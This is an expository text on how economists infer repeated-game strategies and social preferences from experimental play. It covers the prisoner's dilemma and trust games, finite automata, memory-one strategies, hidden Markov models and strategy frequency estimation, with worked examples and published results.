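# Inferring strategies and social preferences from how agents play games

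## Why do a player's moves not reveal what the player wants?

An observer who infers strategies and preferences from play starts with the moves people make in a game and tries to work out the rule behind those moves and what the players care about. A game here is any situation in which what one person gets depends partly on what others do. Most of the evidence comes from experimental economics, where volunteers play for real money under rules the experimenter sets. In the last few years, researchers have also had language models play the same games.

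When a shopper takes an apple but could have had a pear, economists infer that the shopper prefers the apple. They call this method revealed preference. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, points out that this reasoning is clear only when choosers know what each option will bring them. Players in a game usually don't know this, because the outcome also depends on someone else's move. Their moves therefore depend on both what they want and what they expect, and an observer can't separate the two from the moves alone.

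### The standard games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from a 1993 experiment by Andreoni and Miller. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) use them as a teaching example in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
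|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 7, 7 | 0, 12 |
| Defect | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

Economists label the four payoffs T (the temptation to defect, here 12), R (the reward for mutual cooperation, 7), P (the punishment for mutual defection, 4) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns 5 more against a cooperator and 4 more against a defector, so someone who cares only about money and meets the partner once should defect. If both players reason this way, each earns 4 instead of the 7 they would have earned by both cooperating.

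Often the same two people play many rounds in a row. One complete run against the same partner is called a supergame. In many experiments, a random draw after each round decides whether the supergame continues, and the chance that it does is the continuation probability, δ.

Four other games recur in this literature. Bartoš and Levely (2023), in *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies*, describe the usual versions:

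- In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with another who has no say. A selfish dictator gives nothing.
- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A selfish responder takes any positive offer, so a selfish proposer offers the minimum.
- In the trust game, an investor sends some money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it (typically by three), and the trustee sends back as much or as little as they like. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so a selfish investor sends nothing.
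- In the public goods game, group members pay into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies by more than one but less than the number of players and shares out equally. A selfish member pays nothing, though the group earns most if everyone pays in everything.

People depart from the selfish prediction in all of these games. In a worldwide meta-study of trust games that Bartoš and Levely cite, investors sent half their money on average and trustees returned around 37% of what they received. The amount an investor sends does not measure trust alone, because Bartoš and Levely list altruism, attitudes to risk, a liking for efficient outcomes and a dislike of betrayal as further reasons to send money. The dictator game removes any strategic reason to give, but a gift may still come from altruism, discomfort with inequality or a wish to comply with a norm.

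### Four things behind a move

A move depends on the player's preferences over outcomes, on beliefs about the other player, on how deeply the player reasons, and on error. The logit choice rule is a common way of putting these into one formula. For the prisoner's dilemma:

Pr(cooperate) = exp(λ·V(C)) / [exp(λ·V(C)) + exp(λ·V(D))]

V(C) and V(D) are the values that the player expects from cooperating and from defecting. Each is the sum, over the next k rounds, of the utility u that the player attaches to each outcome, weighted by the probabilities p that the player gives to the partner's moves. Here u represents the player's preferences, p the player's beliefs, and k the player's depth of reasoning. The precision λ represents error. At λ = 0 the player chooses either move with equal probability, and as λ grows the player takes the better option almost every time.

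The version in Goeree and colleagues has no k, since their basic examples last a single round. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, add depth as a probability that the player looks only one step ahead instead of to the end of the game. (Depth can also mean the number of steps in "I think that you think that I think", in which case it works through p.)

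Changing any one of the four, such as the player's preferences, can change the move. An altruistic player might value their own payoff plus w times the partner's, as in *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026). Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 7 + 7w and defecting 12, so cooperating is better when w is above 5/7. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 12w and defecting 4 + 4w, so cooperating is better when w is above 1/2. A player with w above 5/7 therefore cooperates whatever the partner does.

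When w is between 1/2 and 5/7, the altruist cooperates with defectors and defects on cooperators. At w = 0.6, the choice depends entirely on whether the player thinks the partner is more likely to cooperate than to defect. Beliefs can also have the opposite effect, making players cooperate when they expect cooperation. Hashidate shows that when P − S is larger than T − R, players from the same pool of altruists can settle into general cooperation or general defection, and expecting either is enough to sustain it.

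Planning depth can also change a player's moves, even when preferences and beliefs stay the same. Suppose a selfish player has a partner who will cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good, with δ = 0.9, so that a supergame lasts ten rounds on average. If the player considers only the current round, it defects, because defecting earns 12 and cooperating earns 7. If it considers the whole future, it cooperates, because steady cooperation earns an expected 70, compared with 48 for defecting now (12 today, then 4 a round). Abels and colleagues give a similar example from the public goods game, where a low contribution could reflect little concern for others, a short planning horizon or a heavy discount on future benefits.

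Goeree and colleagues calculate that players who care only about money but sometimes make errors, with λ = 0.4, would cooperate about 15% of the time in a single round of the game in the table. They note that such errors can account for any one-shot cooperation rate below one half.

Different combinations of these ingredients can also produce the same behavior. Suppose two players are both sure that their partner will defect. One is selfish and rather careless (w = 0, λ = 0.4), and the other is mildly altruistic and more careful (w = 0.25, λ = 0.8). The selfish player loses 4 units of utility by cooperating and the altruist only 2, but the altruist is twice as sensitive to each unit, so the formula gives both a 17% chance of cooperating. If both were instead sure that their partner would cooperate, the chance would be 12% for the selfish player and 7% for the altruist. An observer who knew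 their beliefs and saw plenty of play under each belief could therefore tell them apart.

However, no amount of such variation can separate the scale of u from λ, because doubling every utility and halving λ leaves every probability unchanged. Abels and colleagues deal with this by making the weights in the utility function sum to one, which is a convention rather than a finding about the player.

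The hard part is knowing the player's beliefs. Manski's example is a proposer in the ultimatum game. Suppose there are 10 dollars to divide and six types of proposer. Half of them want only their own money. The others want fairness in a strong form, so they maximise their own payoff multiplied by the responder's. Each half is split among three views about how likely a responder is to accept. The table gives the offer, in dollars, that each type makes.

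| | Acceptance 50% likely at 0, certain from 5 | Acceptance impossible at 0, certain from 5 | Acceptance impossible at 0, certain only at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants own money | 2.50 | 5 | 5 |
| Wants fairness | 5 | 5 | 6.67 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four care only about their own money. In this example, a proposer who fears rejection makes the same offer that experimenters have often taken as evidence of a widespread taste for fairness. The rows matter as much as the columns, since the selfish proposer offers 2.50 or 5 depending only on expectations.

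Economists usually deal with this problem by assuming that players' expectations are correct. Manski finds that implausible, because a player trying to work out how others behave faces the same inference problem as an economist watching the game, usually with less data. Manski proposes asking people for their expectations, as probabilities, and using the answers alongside their choices.

### Strategies and preferences

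In a repeated game, the difference between a strategy and a preference also matters. A strategy is a rule that gives a move, or a probability of each move, after every possible history of the supergame, including histories that never occur. A preference is the reason the player would make those moves. The strategies Always Cooperate and Always Defect each make the same move in every round, whatever has happened before. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until anyone defects and then defects for the rest of the supergame.

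People with quite different preferences can play the same strategy. A person might play tit-for-tat because it makes money against partners who retaliate, because they enjoy returning kindness and resent being exploited, or because they think people should return favors and consider that reason enough.

The same preference can also lead to different strategies, depending on the partner. Suppose the selfish player has the same payoffs as before and δ = 0.9. Against a partner who plays Always Cooperate, defecting throughout earns an expected 120 and cooperating throughout earns 70. Against Always Defect, defecting throughout earns 40 and cooperating throughout earns 0. Against grim trigger, defecting throughout earns 48 and cooperating throughout earns 70. A selfish player who knew each partner's strategy would therefore defect against the first two and cooperate with the third, and an observer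 who saw only the third pairing might well call that player kind.

### Ten rounds of cooperation

Suppose two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate for ten rounds, until a random draw ends the supergame. What has an observer learned about either player?

Always Defect could have produced this record only through an unlikely run of mistakes. Always Cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all remain possible, because each would produce exactly this record with a partner who never defected. The three differ only in how they respond to a defection.

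The player's motive is also unclear from the moves. A selfish player who expects the partner to retaliate cooperates in all ten rounds, since cooperating earns 70 and defecting earns 48. An altruist with w = 0.8 who has no fear of retaliation and expects the partner to cooperate regardless also cooperates in every round, because each round of cooperation is worth 12.6 to this player and each defection 12. The selfish explanation is plausible. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many experiments and found cooperation more likely where repetition allows an equilibrium to support it, so that the threat of losing future cooperation could keep even selfish players cooperating. (With the payoffs above, that requires δ of at least 5/8.) But this pattern across experiments doesn't show whether a player in this particular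 pair is selfish or altruistic.

Econometricians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the type available, here observed behaviour, would determine its value (Lewbel, 2018, *The Identification Zoo*). Two explanations are observationally equivalent in a game if they predict the same behaviour in it. For two players who never make mistakes and never defect first, Always Cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger are observationally equivalent because all three predict unbroken cooperation. Observing more rounds would not distinguish them, so the player's strategy is not identified.

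Lack of data is a different problem, and a small change to the example produces it. Let the partner make the wrong move by accident in 1% of rounds. About nine in ten ten-round records will still be clean, so a single record will probably be as useless as before. But over many supergames slips will turn up. If the partner slips once and goes back to cooperating, a player using Always Cooperate carries on, one using tit-for-tat defects once and then resumes, and one using grim trigger never cooperates again. The strategy is now identified. An observer with one clean record simply has too little data, and more supergames will cure that. (Estimating how common each strategy is in a group takes some statistical machinery, which comes later.)

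The slips also separate the altruist, who keeps cooperating after a defection, from the selfish player who plays grim trigger because they expect the partner to play it. But they cannot separate that selfish player from someone who plays grim trigger out of loyalty and resentment, and who likes cooperating with a partner until that partner lets them down. These two players make the same move after every history, so watching more supergames would not help an observer tell them apart. That requires another kind of evidence, such as the player's stated beliefs, or a different game. For example, if both players knew which round was the last, the selfish player would defect in it because the partner would have no later round in which to punish them.

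The milder version of this is common in real experiments. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against either an AI chatbot or another person. Among those who could chat with their partner before every round, tit-for-tat was the most common estimated strategy against a human, at 40%, but was absent against the AI. Always Cooperate accounted for 40% against the AI and 15% against a human.

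That could be because people have the same preferences but different expectations of each kind of partner, or because they feel differently about machines. It may also be partly an artefact, since the chatbot rarely defected first, and tit-for-tat against a partner who never defects produces the same moves as unconditional cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge that cooperation was so high that few histories include a defection, and that their estimates describe play consistent with a strategy but don't cleanly separate conditional from unconditional cooperation.

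## How can a repeated-game strategy be written down so that data can be compared with it?

To check a strategy against recorded play, an observer has to know which move it prescribes after every history that comes up. Listing these moves quickly becomes impractical. In a five-round prisoner's dilemma, a strategy that reacts only to the partner's moves has 31 histories to cover (1 before the first round, then 2, 4, 8 and 16). With two possible moves after each history, there are about 2.1 billion such deterministic strategies. Researchers therefore use shorter notations, each of which can express only some strategies.

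### Finite automata

A finite automaton has a few states. Each state prescribes a move, and a transition rule gives the next state once the partner has moved. In the automata below, play starts in state 1.

| Strategy | State | Move | Next state if partner cooperates | Next state if partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
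| | 2 | Defect | 2 | 2 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1 | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | Cooperate | 1 | 3 |
| | 3 | Defect | 1 | 3 |

Tit-for-two-tats defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row, so it needs a third state to record that the partner has just defected once. If the partner plays C, D, C, D, D, C (C for cooperate, D for defect), tit-for-tat plays C, C, D, C, D, D, grim trigger plays C, C, D, D, D, D, and tit-for-two-tats plays C, C, C, C, C, D.

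Economists call a strategy lenient if it doesn't punish a first defection straight away, and forgiving if it returns to cooperation after punishing. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient, grim trigger is neither, and tit-for-two-tats is both. A grim trigger that waits for two defections in a row is lenient but not forgiving.

The grim trigger in the table starts punishing only after the partner defects, whereas under the usual definition a defection by either player starts the punishment. The two versions play identically for a player who never makes mistakes, because that player's first defection always follows one by the partner. If mistakes are possible, the machine needs both players' moves as input to follow the usual definition.

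Finite automata can count up to any fixed number, so they can represent strategies such as punishing for exactly two rounds or defecting from round four onwards. They can't represent a rule that needs unlimited memory, such as cooperating whenever the partner has cooperated in more than half of the earlier rounds.

### Choosing among machines

Engle-Warnick and Slonim (2006), in *Inferring repeated-game strategies from actions*, used automata to infer strategies from players' moves in a trust game. The investor and the trustee each start a round with 40 cents. If the investor sends the money, it doubles, and the trustee either keeps all 120 cents, leaving the investor with nothing, or returns enough to leave both with 60. In each of four sessions, 14 people played 20 supergames with δ = 0.8 and then 20 of exactly five rounds.

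A machine fits a supergame if it produces every move the player made, given the partner's actual moves. Adding a machine to a set can never reduce the number of supergames that at least one machine fits, so fit alone would always favour the largest set. Engle-Warnick and Slonim therefore required each extra machine to fit at least another 5% of the supergames, a threshold they chose from simulations with noisy players.

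For investors in the games of uncertain length, the best single machine fitted 202 of 280 supergames and the best pair fitted 211. A second machine needed to add 14 and added only 9, so one machine was kept. For trustees, the best sets of one, two, three and four machines fitted 161, 192, 212 and 224 supergames. The fourth machine added only 12, so three were kept. Each set was then tested on sessions with other players. This test reduced the set for trustees in the five-round games, where six machines passed the threshold in the first sample but only a set of three held up in the second.

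The only investor machine was a version of grim trigger, which sends money until the trustee keeps it and then never sends again. It fitted 72% of supergames in the first sample and 67% in the second. The most common trustee machine returned money, kept it once after a round in which the investor sent nothing, and then went back to returning it. People evidently played differently when they knew which round was the last. In the five-round games, most of the machines stopped cooperating at a set round, which was round four or five for investors and round three or four for trustees.

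The 72% fit is weaker evidence for the trigger than it seems, because a machine that always sends, whatever the trustee does, fitted 170 of the 280 supergames. Adding the trigger raised that by a net 32. The two machines make the same moves until a trustee keeps the money, and with δ = 0.8 about one supergame in five ends after a single round, before the machines can differ. Engle-Warnick and Slonim had even less data on what trustees did after keeping the money in the first round. They could observe this in only about 3% of supergames, and the machine they inferred for it differed between the first ten supergames and the last ten.

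### Memory-one vectors

A memory-one strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the table, the first letter of each outcome is the player's own move. The entries follow *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Backhaus and Breitmoser, 2022).

| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
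|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger (memory-one version) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Semi-grim | 0.9 or 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Win-stay-lose-shift repeats the last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs (T or R) and otherwise switches. The semi-grim numbers are round approximations. Semi-grim's first-round entry has two values because Backhaus and Breitmoser distinguish strong cooperators, who usually begin by cooperating, from cautious ones, who usually don't.

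Vectors are easy to compare with data, since an observer can count how often a player cooperates after each outcome. They can also represent strategies that randomise, which the machines above cannot. But they can't represent tit-for-two-tats. After CD, that strategy defects if the partner also defected in the round before and cooperates otherwise, while a vector has only one probability of cooperating after CD.

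Grim trigger doesn't quite fit into five numbers either. The memory-one version cooperates in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and at no other time. If nobody errs, this is enough: after the first defection the player defects, so mutual cooperation never comes back and the player defects for good. A slip can break the match:

| Round | Player | Partner | Memory-one version prescribes | True grim trigger prescribes |
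|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | C |
| 2 | C | D | C | C |
| 3 | C (by mistake) | C | D | D |
| 4 | | | C | D |

In round 3 the player means to punish but cooperates by accident, and the partner is cooperating again. Since both players cooperated in that round, the memory-one version cooperates in round 4. True grim trigger still defects because of what happened in round 2. With a tremble probability of 5% and a partner who cooperates throughout, the chance of at least one such accidental return to cooperation within ten rounds of punishment is 40%.

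An observer can test for true grim trigger by using a regression to check whether an old defection still affects a player's move after controlling for the last round. Engle-Warnick (2007) ran such regressions on the play of 214 people in *Five Indefinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*. Players reacted to the partner's last move in four of the five games, including one with prisoner's dilemma payoffs. They reacted to any earlier defection only as investors in a trust game and in a coordination game, where both players do best by matching on the same move. However, these regressions describe average responses, which a mixture of players with different rules could also produce.

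### Randomising once or every round

A player whose moves look erratic may be using one of three kinds of strategy. A player with a pure strategy plus trembles follows one fixed rule and occasionally slips. A player with a mixed strategy picks a pure strategy at random before the supergame and keeps it throughout. A player with a behaviour strategy, such as semi-grim, randomises afresh in each round.

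Suppose a player cooperates after half of the partner's defections. Tit-for-tat with 5% trembles can't explain this, because the player would then cooperate after only about 5% of defections. The player could be tossing a coin before each supergame to choose between tit-for-tat and Always Cooperate, or tossing one after each defection to decide whether to cooperate. If the partner defects only once per supergame, both produce cooperation after half of the defections, and more supergames of the same kind won't show which one the player is doing.

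Two defections in the same supergame will. The player who tosses the coin beforehand responds in the same way both times, while the player who tosses it each time does so in only half of the supergames. (A behaviour strategy with a longer memory could imitate the first player exactly, by making the second response depend on the first. The test is really about whether the randomness is fresh.)

Backhaus and Breitmoser looked for evidence of randomising in 12 experiments with almost 145,000 decisions. They examined players who had, at least five times, cooperated while their opponent defected. All the deterministic strategies in the table above prescribe defection after this outcome. In the second halves of sessions, only 141 of 448 such players had a cooperation rate after this outcome that differed significantly from one half. After mutual defection, the rate differed significantly from one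 half for 1,151 of 1,278 players.

The test is weak for players with few observations. Someone with exactly five registers as different from one half only if all five moves are the same, and a player who follows tit-for-tat but slips 10% of the time would manage that 59% of the time. Even so, trembles of that size would have given well over 141. But the counts pool several supergames per player, so they can't show whether people randomised every round or changed strategy between supergames. (Whether semi-grim is the right description of such players is in dispute, and a later section takes that up.)

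### Hidden Markov models

In a hidden Markov model, the player has an internal state that the observer can't see. The state may change at random from one round to the next, and the player's move may be random given the state. Kleiman-Weiner, Tenenbaum and Zhou (2018), in *Non-parametric Bayesian inference of strategies in repeated games*, show that letting the transitions depend on the partner's last move turns the model into an automaton with random transitions. Their semi-grim machine has a cooperating state and a defecting state. If the partner's move matches the current state, the machine stays in that state. Otherwise, the next state is the cooperating one with probability 0.4.

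The hidden state can also be the player's current strategy, which allows for players who switch strategies. Suppose a player starts with either tit-for-tat or Always Defect, each with probability one half. After every round the player switches to the other strategy with probability 0.1, and in every round the player makes the wrong move with probability 0.1. The partner always cooperates, so tit-for-tat prescribes cooperation in every round. The observer sees the player cooperate once and then defect twice.

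The forward recursion works through the rounds in order. For each state s it keeps a number f, the joint probability of the moves so far and of being in s now:

f_t(s) = Pr(move in round t | s) × Σ_r f_{t−1}(r) · Pr(switch from r to s)

The sum runs over the states r that the player could have been in one round earlier, including s itself.

| Round | Move | f for tit-for-tat | f for Always Defect | Chance of tit-for-tat |
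|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 90% |
| 2 | D | 0.1 × (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1) = 0.041 | 0.9 × (0.45 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.081 | 34% |
| 3 | D | 0.1 × (0.041 × 0.9 + 0.081 × 0.1) = 0.0045 | 0.9 × (0.041 × 0.1 + 0.081 × 0.9) = 0.0693 | 6% |

After three rounds, the player has probably switched to Always Defect, or was using it from the start and slipped in round 1. If the player had cooperated in round 3, the probability of tit-for-tat would have risen back to 84%, and the defection in round 2 would have looked like a slip.

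The two numbers in the last row add up to 0.074, the probability of the whole record under this model. Without switching it would be 0.045, so this record favours a model with switching, though three moves are far too few to settle it. Estimation consists of finding the switching and error probabilities that make the full data most likely, or of combining that likelihood with prior beliefs. (The next section does the same for a population of players with different strategies.)

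Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2014), in *A hidden Markov model for the detection of pure and mixed strategy*, applied the idea to people who played 200 rounds against a computer. In one of their games, the row player wins by matching the column player's choice of Left or Right, and in equilibrium both choose Left two thirds of the time. The hidden states were always playing Left, always playing Right, tossing a fair coin and playing the equilibrium mix. From one round to the next, row players stayed in either randomising state with a probability of about 0.95 and in either pure state with a probability of about 0.75.

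The state labels should be read with some caution, because a single choice of Left is only a third more likely under the equilibrium mix than under the coin toss. When Shachat and colleagues estimated the four probabilities from the data, row players in the state labelled equilibrium chose Left with a probability nearer three quarters than the equilibrium two thirds.

Hidden Markov models also need long records. Engle-Warnick and Slonim tried a probabilistic version of their machines and found that, with supergames of about five rounds, it couldn't recover the strategies they had used to simulate the data. Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments*, had people play 100 rounds. They fitted models in which a player who leaves a state never returns to it, which suits people who are learning, and concluded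 that experiments of fewer than 25 rounds capture mostly the learning phase.

All these methods except the last require the researcher to choose the candidate strategies or the number of states in advance. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also avoid this by allowing any number of states and giving simpler machines a higher prior probability. In simulations, their method recovered tit-for-two-tats and semi-grim without being given either as a candidate, but it was less accurate when there were wrong moves in 20% of rounds.

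They then applied it to 41 pairs from a 2011 experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette and found mostly Always Cooperate and Always Defect, with little tit-for-tat. Many of those pairs had cooperated or defected in every round. Tit-for-tat fits unbroken cooperation as well as Always Cooperate does, but it needs two states instead of one, so the method, which favors simpler machines, selects Always Cooperate.

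## How is the share of players using each strategy estimated?

Most researchers estimate how common each strategy is with a method from Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), which economists call strategy frequency estimation. The analyst lists candidate strategies, assumes that each player follows one of them with occasional slips, and looks for the shares that make the recorded moves most likely. This is a finite mixture model, in which each player belongs to one of a few types and the analyst estimates the size of each type without observing who belongs to it.

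### One player

For each strategy, the analyst counts how many of the player's moves match the prescribed ones. Suppose the player made n moves and m of them match. If the player trembles (makes the wrong move) with probability ε in each round, independently of other rounds, the probability of the record is

L = (1 − ε)^m · ε^(n − m)

Here is a six-round supergame with ε = 0.1:

| | Moves in rounds 1 to 6 | Matches | Likelihood |
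|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C C D C C C | | |
| Player | C C C D C C | | |
| Tit-for-tat prescribes | C C C D C C | 6 | 0.9^6 ≈ 0.53 |
| Grim trigger prescribes | C C C D D D | 4 | 0.9^4 × 0.1^2 ≈ 0.0066 |
| Always Defect prescribes | D D D D D D | 1 | 0.9 × 0.1^5 ≈ 0.000009 |

The probability that the player uses a given strategy is the strategy's likelihood times its share in the population, divided by the sum of these products over all strategies. If each of the three strategies has a share of one third, the probability is about 99% for tit-for-tat and about 1% for grim trigger.

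That 99% depends heavily on the list. Always Cooperate matches five of the six moves, so adding it lowers tit-for-tat to 89%. Dal Bó and Fréchette's list also has win-stay-lose-shift and a strategy they call T2, which punishes a defection for two rounds and then returns to cooperation. Both also match five moves. With all six strategies on the list and equal shares, tit-for-tat gets 74%.

If the partner had never defected and the player had cooperated throughout, tit-for-tat and grim trigger would both match all six moves, and both would have a likelihood of 0.53. Their shares relative to each other would therefore stay the same. If the three strategies on the list started with equal shares, tit-for-tat and grim trigger would end up with 50% each, and Always Defect with about one in a million.

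### A whole group

For a group, the analyst adds up the log-likelihoods of the players. With p_k for the share of strategy k, n_i for the number of moves player i made and m_ik for how many of them match strategy k:

ln L = Σ_i ln [ Σ_k p_k · (1 − ε)^(m_ik) · ε^(n_i − m_ik) ]

The matches are counted over all of a player's supergames together, so the formula assumes that nobody changes strategy between supergames.

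Finding the shares and the ε that maximise this expression would be easy if the analyst knew which strategy each player used. The analyst doesn't know this, so the expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between two steps. In the expectation step, it uses the current shares and ε to calculate the probability that each player uses each strategy, as above. In the maximisation step, it sets each share to the average of those probabilities over players, and sets ε to the expected proportion of moves that don't match the player's strategy. It repeats the two steps until the likelihood stops rising.

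Suppose there are three players with six moves each. Ana is the player in the table. Ben cooperated in every round with a partner who did the same, and Cal defected in every round against a partner who did the same. Starting from equal shares and ε = 0.1, the first expectation step gives:

| | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 0% |
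| Cal | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| Average (new share) | 53% | 20% | 27% |

The expected number of mismatches is 0.21 out of 18 moves, so ε drops to 0.011. On the next pass, tit-for-tat has a larger share than grim trigger, so the probability that Ben is using tit-for-tat rises to 72%. The estimated shares converge to two thirds tit-for-tat, one third Always Defect and no grim trigger.

So the estimate counts Ben as a tit-for-tat player even though his choices fit grim trigger just as well. This is because Ana is the only cooperator whose partner ever defected, and she played tit-for-tat. Counting Ben this way is reasonable if players whose partners never defected are like those whose partners did. If Ana's partner had never defected either, every split between the two strategies would have given the same likelihood, and the reported split would have depended on the starting values.

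### Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates

Dal Bó and Fréchette recruited 266 undergraduates at New York University. The payoffs T, P and S were fixed at 50, 25 and 12 points. R was 32, 40 or 48 points and the continuation probability δ was 1/2 or 3/4, which makes six treatments. Each player played between 23 and 77 supergames and changed partners after each one. The estimates use only supergames that began after 110 rounds of play, when behaviour was more likely to have settled. The table gives the shares in percent.

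| | δ = 1/2, R = 32 | δ = 1/2, R = 40 | δ = 1/2, R = 48 | δ = 3/4, R = 32 | δ = 3/4, R = 40 | δ = 3/4, R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 92 | 78 | 53 | 65 | 11 | 0 |
| Always Cooperate | 0 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 30 | 8 |
| Grim trigger | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 12 |
| Tit-for-tat | 8 | 10 | 38 | 35 | 33 | 56 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
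| Tremble ε | 6 | 14 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 3 |

(The paper reports a noise parameter γ in place of ε. The two are related by ε = 1/(1 + exp(1/γ)).)

Cooperation can't be an equilibrium in the first treatment, and nearly everyone defects there. Tit-for-tat is the most common cooperative strategy in all six treatments. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that tit-for-tat and Always Defect alone could account for 80% of the data. They could not reject at the 5% level, in any treatment, the hypothesis that players used only these two strategies.

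That result is weaker than it sounds, because the data distinguish cooperators from defectors much better than they distinguish types of cooperators. With δ = 3/4 and R = 40, the estimated shares of Always Cooperate, grim trigger and tit-for-tat are 30%, 27% and 33%, with standard errors of 12, 20 and 19 percentage points. These errors are large enough that grim trigger could be either absent from that treatment or the most common strategy in it.

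The shares also don't show how well the strategies fit. Bland's textbook chapter *Application: Strategy Frequency Estimation* lists the match counts for six players in the first treatment, each with 25 moves. Three of them defected every time. Another defected 13 times and cooperated 12 times, matching tit-for-tat on 11 moves and grim trigger on 5. Always Defect describes this player about as well as a coin toss would. Yet with the estimated shares and ε, the formula gives a probability above 99.9% that this player uses Always Defect, because tit-for-tat is the only other strategy with a positive share and it matches two fewer moves.

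### Adding errors on purpose

Accidental defections help to separate tit-for-tat, grim trigger and Always Cooperate, as in the earlier example of a partner who slips. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports an experiment in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's move. The chance was 1/8 in the main treatments, 1/16 in one control and zero in another. Players knew the error rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

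The 384 participants played at Harvard with δ = 7/8. A player who cooperated lost c points and gave the partner b points, with b/c equal to 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. Always Defect is the only equilibrium when b/c is 1.5, but the other ratios also allow cooperative equilibria. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated strategies from each session's last four supergames, which lasted about eight rounds on average. They compared each strategy with the moves that players intended, so ε here measures the players' own slips and excludes the errors the computer imposed.

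Fudenberg and colleagues started with 20 candidate strategies, some of them from the theoretical literature. Many players said in a questionnaire that they gave a partner the benefit of the doubt after a first defection, so the list also included several lenient strategies, along with some that try to exploit lenient partners by opening with a defection. Nine of the 20, including win-stay-lose-shift, never had a share significantly above zero in the main treatments. The table groups the remaining 11 and adds up their shares, in percent.

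| | b/c = 1.5, errors 1/8 | b/c = 2, errors 1/8 | b/c = 2.5, errors 1/8 | b/c = 4, errors 1/8 | b/c = 4, errors 1/16 | b/c = 4, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect, or tit-for-tat opening with a defection | 43 | 17 | 19 | 23 | 10 | 16 |
| Always Cooperate | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| Grim trigger | 14 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| Forgiving but not lenient (tit-for-tat, two-tits-for-one-tat) | 25 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 4 | 29 |
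| Lenient but not forgiving (grim after two or three rounds with a defection) | 12 | 46 | 26 | 16 | 9 | 16 |
| Lenient and forgiving (tit-for-two-tats, tit-for-three-tats, two-tits-for-two-tats) | 6 | 14 | 33 | 41 | 74 | 0 |

With errors and a ratio of 2 or more, more than half of the players used a lenient strategy. As the ratio rose from 2 to 4, they moved from strategies that never forgive towards strategies that do. Between 6% and 9% of players in these three treatments used tit-for-tat, the leading cooperative strategy in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data. Tit-for-three-tats had the largest share of any strategy in the table, 42%, when the error rate was 1/16.

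The column without errors is very different, though part of the difference could be an artefact. Players had few defections to respond to, so some of the 24% classified as Always Cooperate may be lenient players. But the raw moves also show more leniency when there were errors. At b/c = 4, players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 42% of the time without errors, 77% with an error rate of 1/16 and 66% with 1/8. In a regression, players' moves depended significantly on what the partner had done two rounds earlier when there were errors, but not when there were none.

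So the errors made strategies easier to identify, but they also changed the strategies players used. Many players said in the questionnaire that they let the first defection pass because it might have been an accident, whereas in an error-free game any defection must be deliberate. The shares in the noisy treatments therefore can't be used to infer what players would have done in an error-free game.

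### Which strategies to include

A player whose real strategy is missing from the list will be assigned to whichever candidate comes closest. Fudenberg and colleagues simulated players who use generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates at random after a defection, and found that their method classified them as tit-for-three-tats players. They then allowed for strategies that randomise, and concluded that most of the leniency in their data still came from players who look back more than one round. They describe this as only a first step towards testing for randomisation. (A later section compares estimates of this kind with strategies that players wrote down themselves.)

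A very long list of strategies also causes problems, because it splits the same players among near-identical strategies and requires estimating more shares from the same data. In another simulation, Fudenberg and colleagues found that four supergames of about eight rounds each were enough to detect strategies used by at least 5% of players, but that the method could miss rarer ones.

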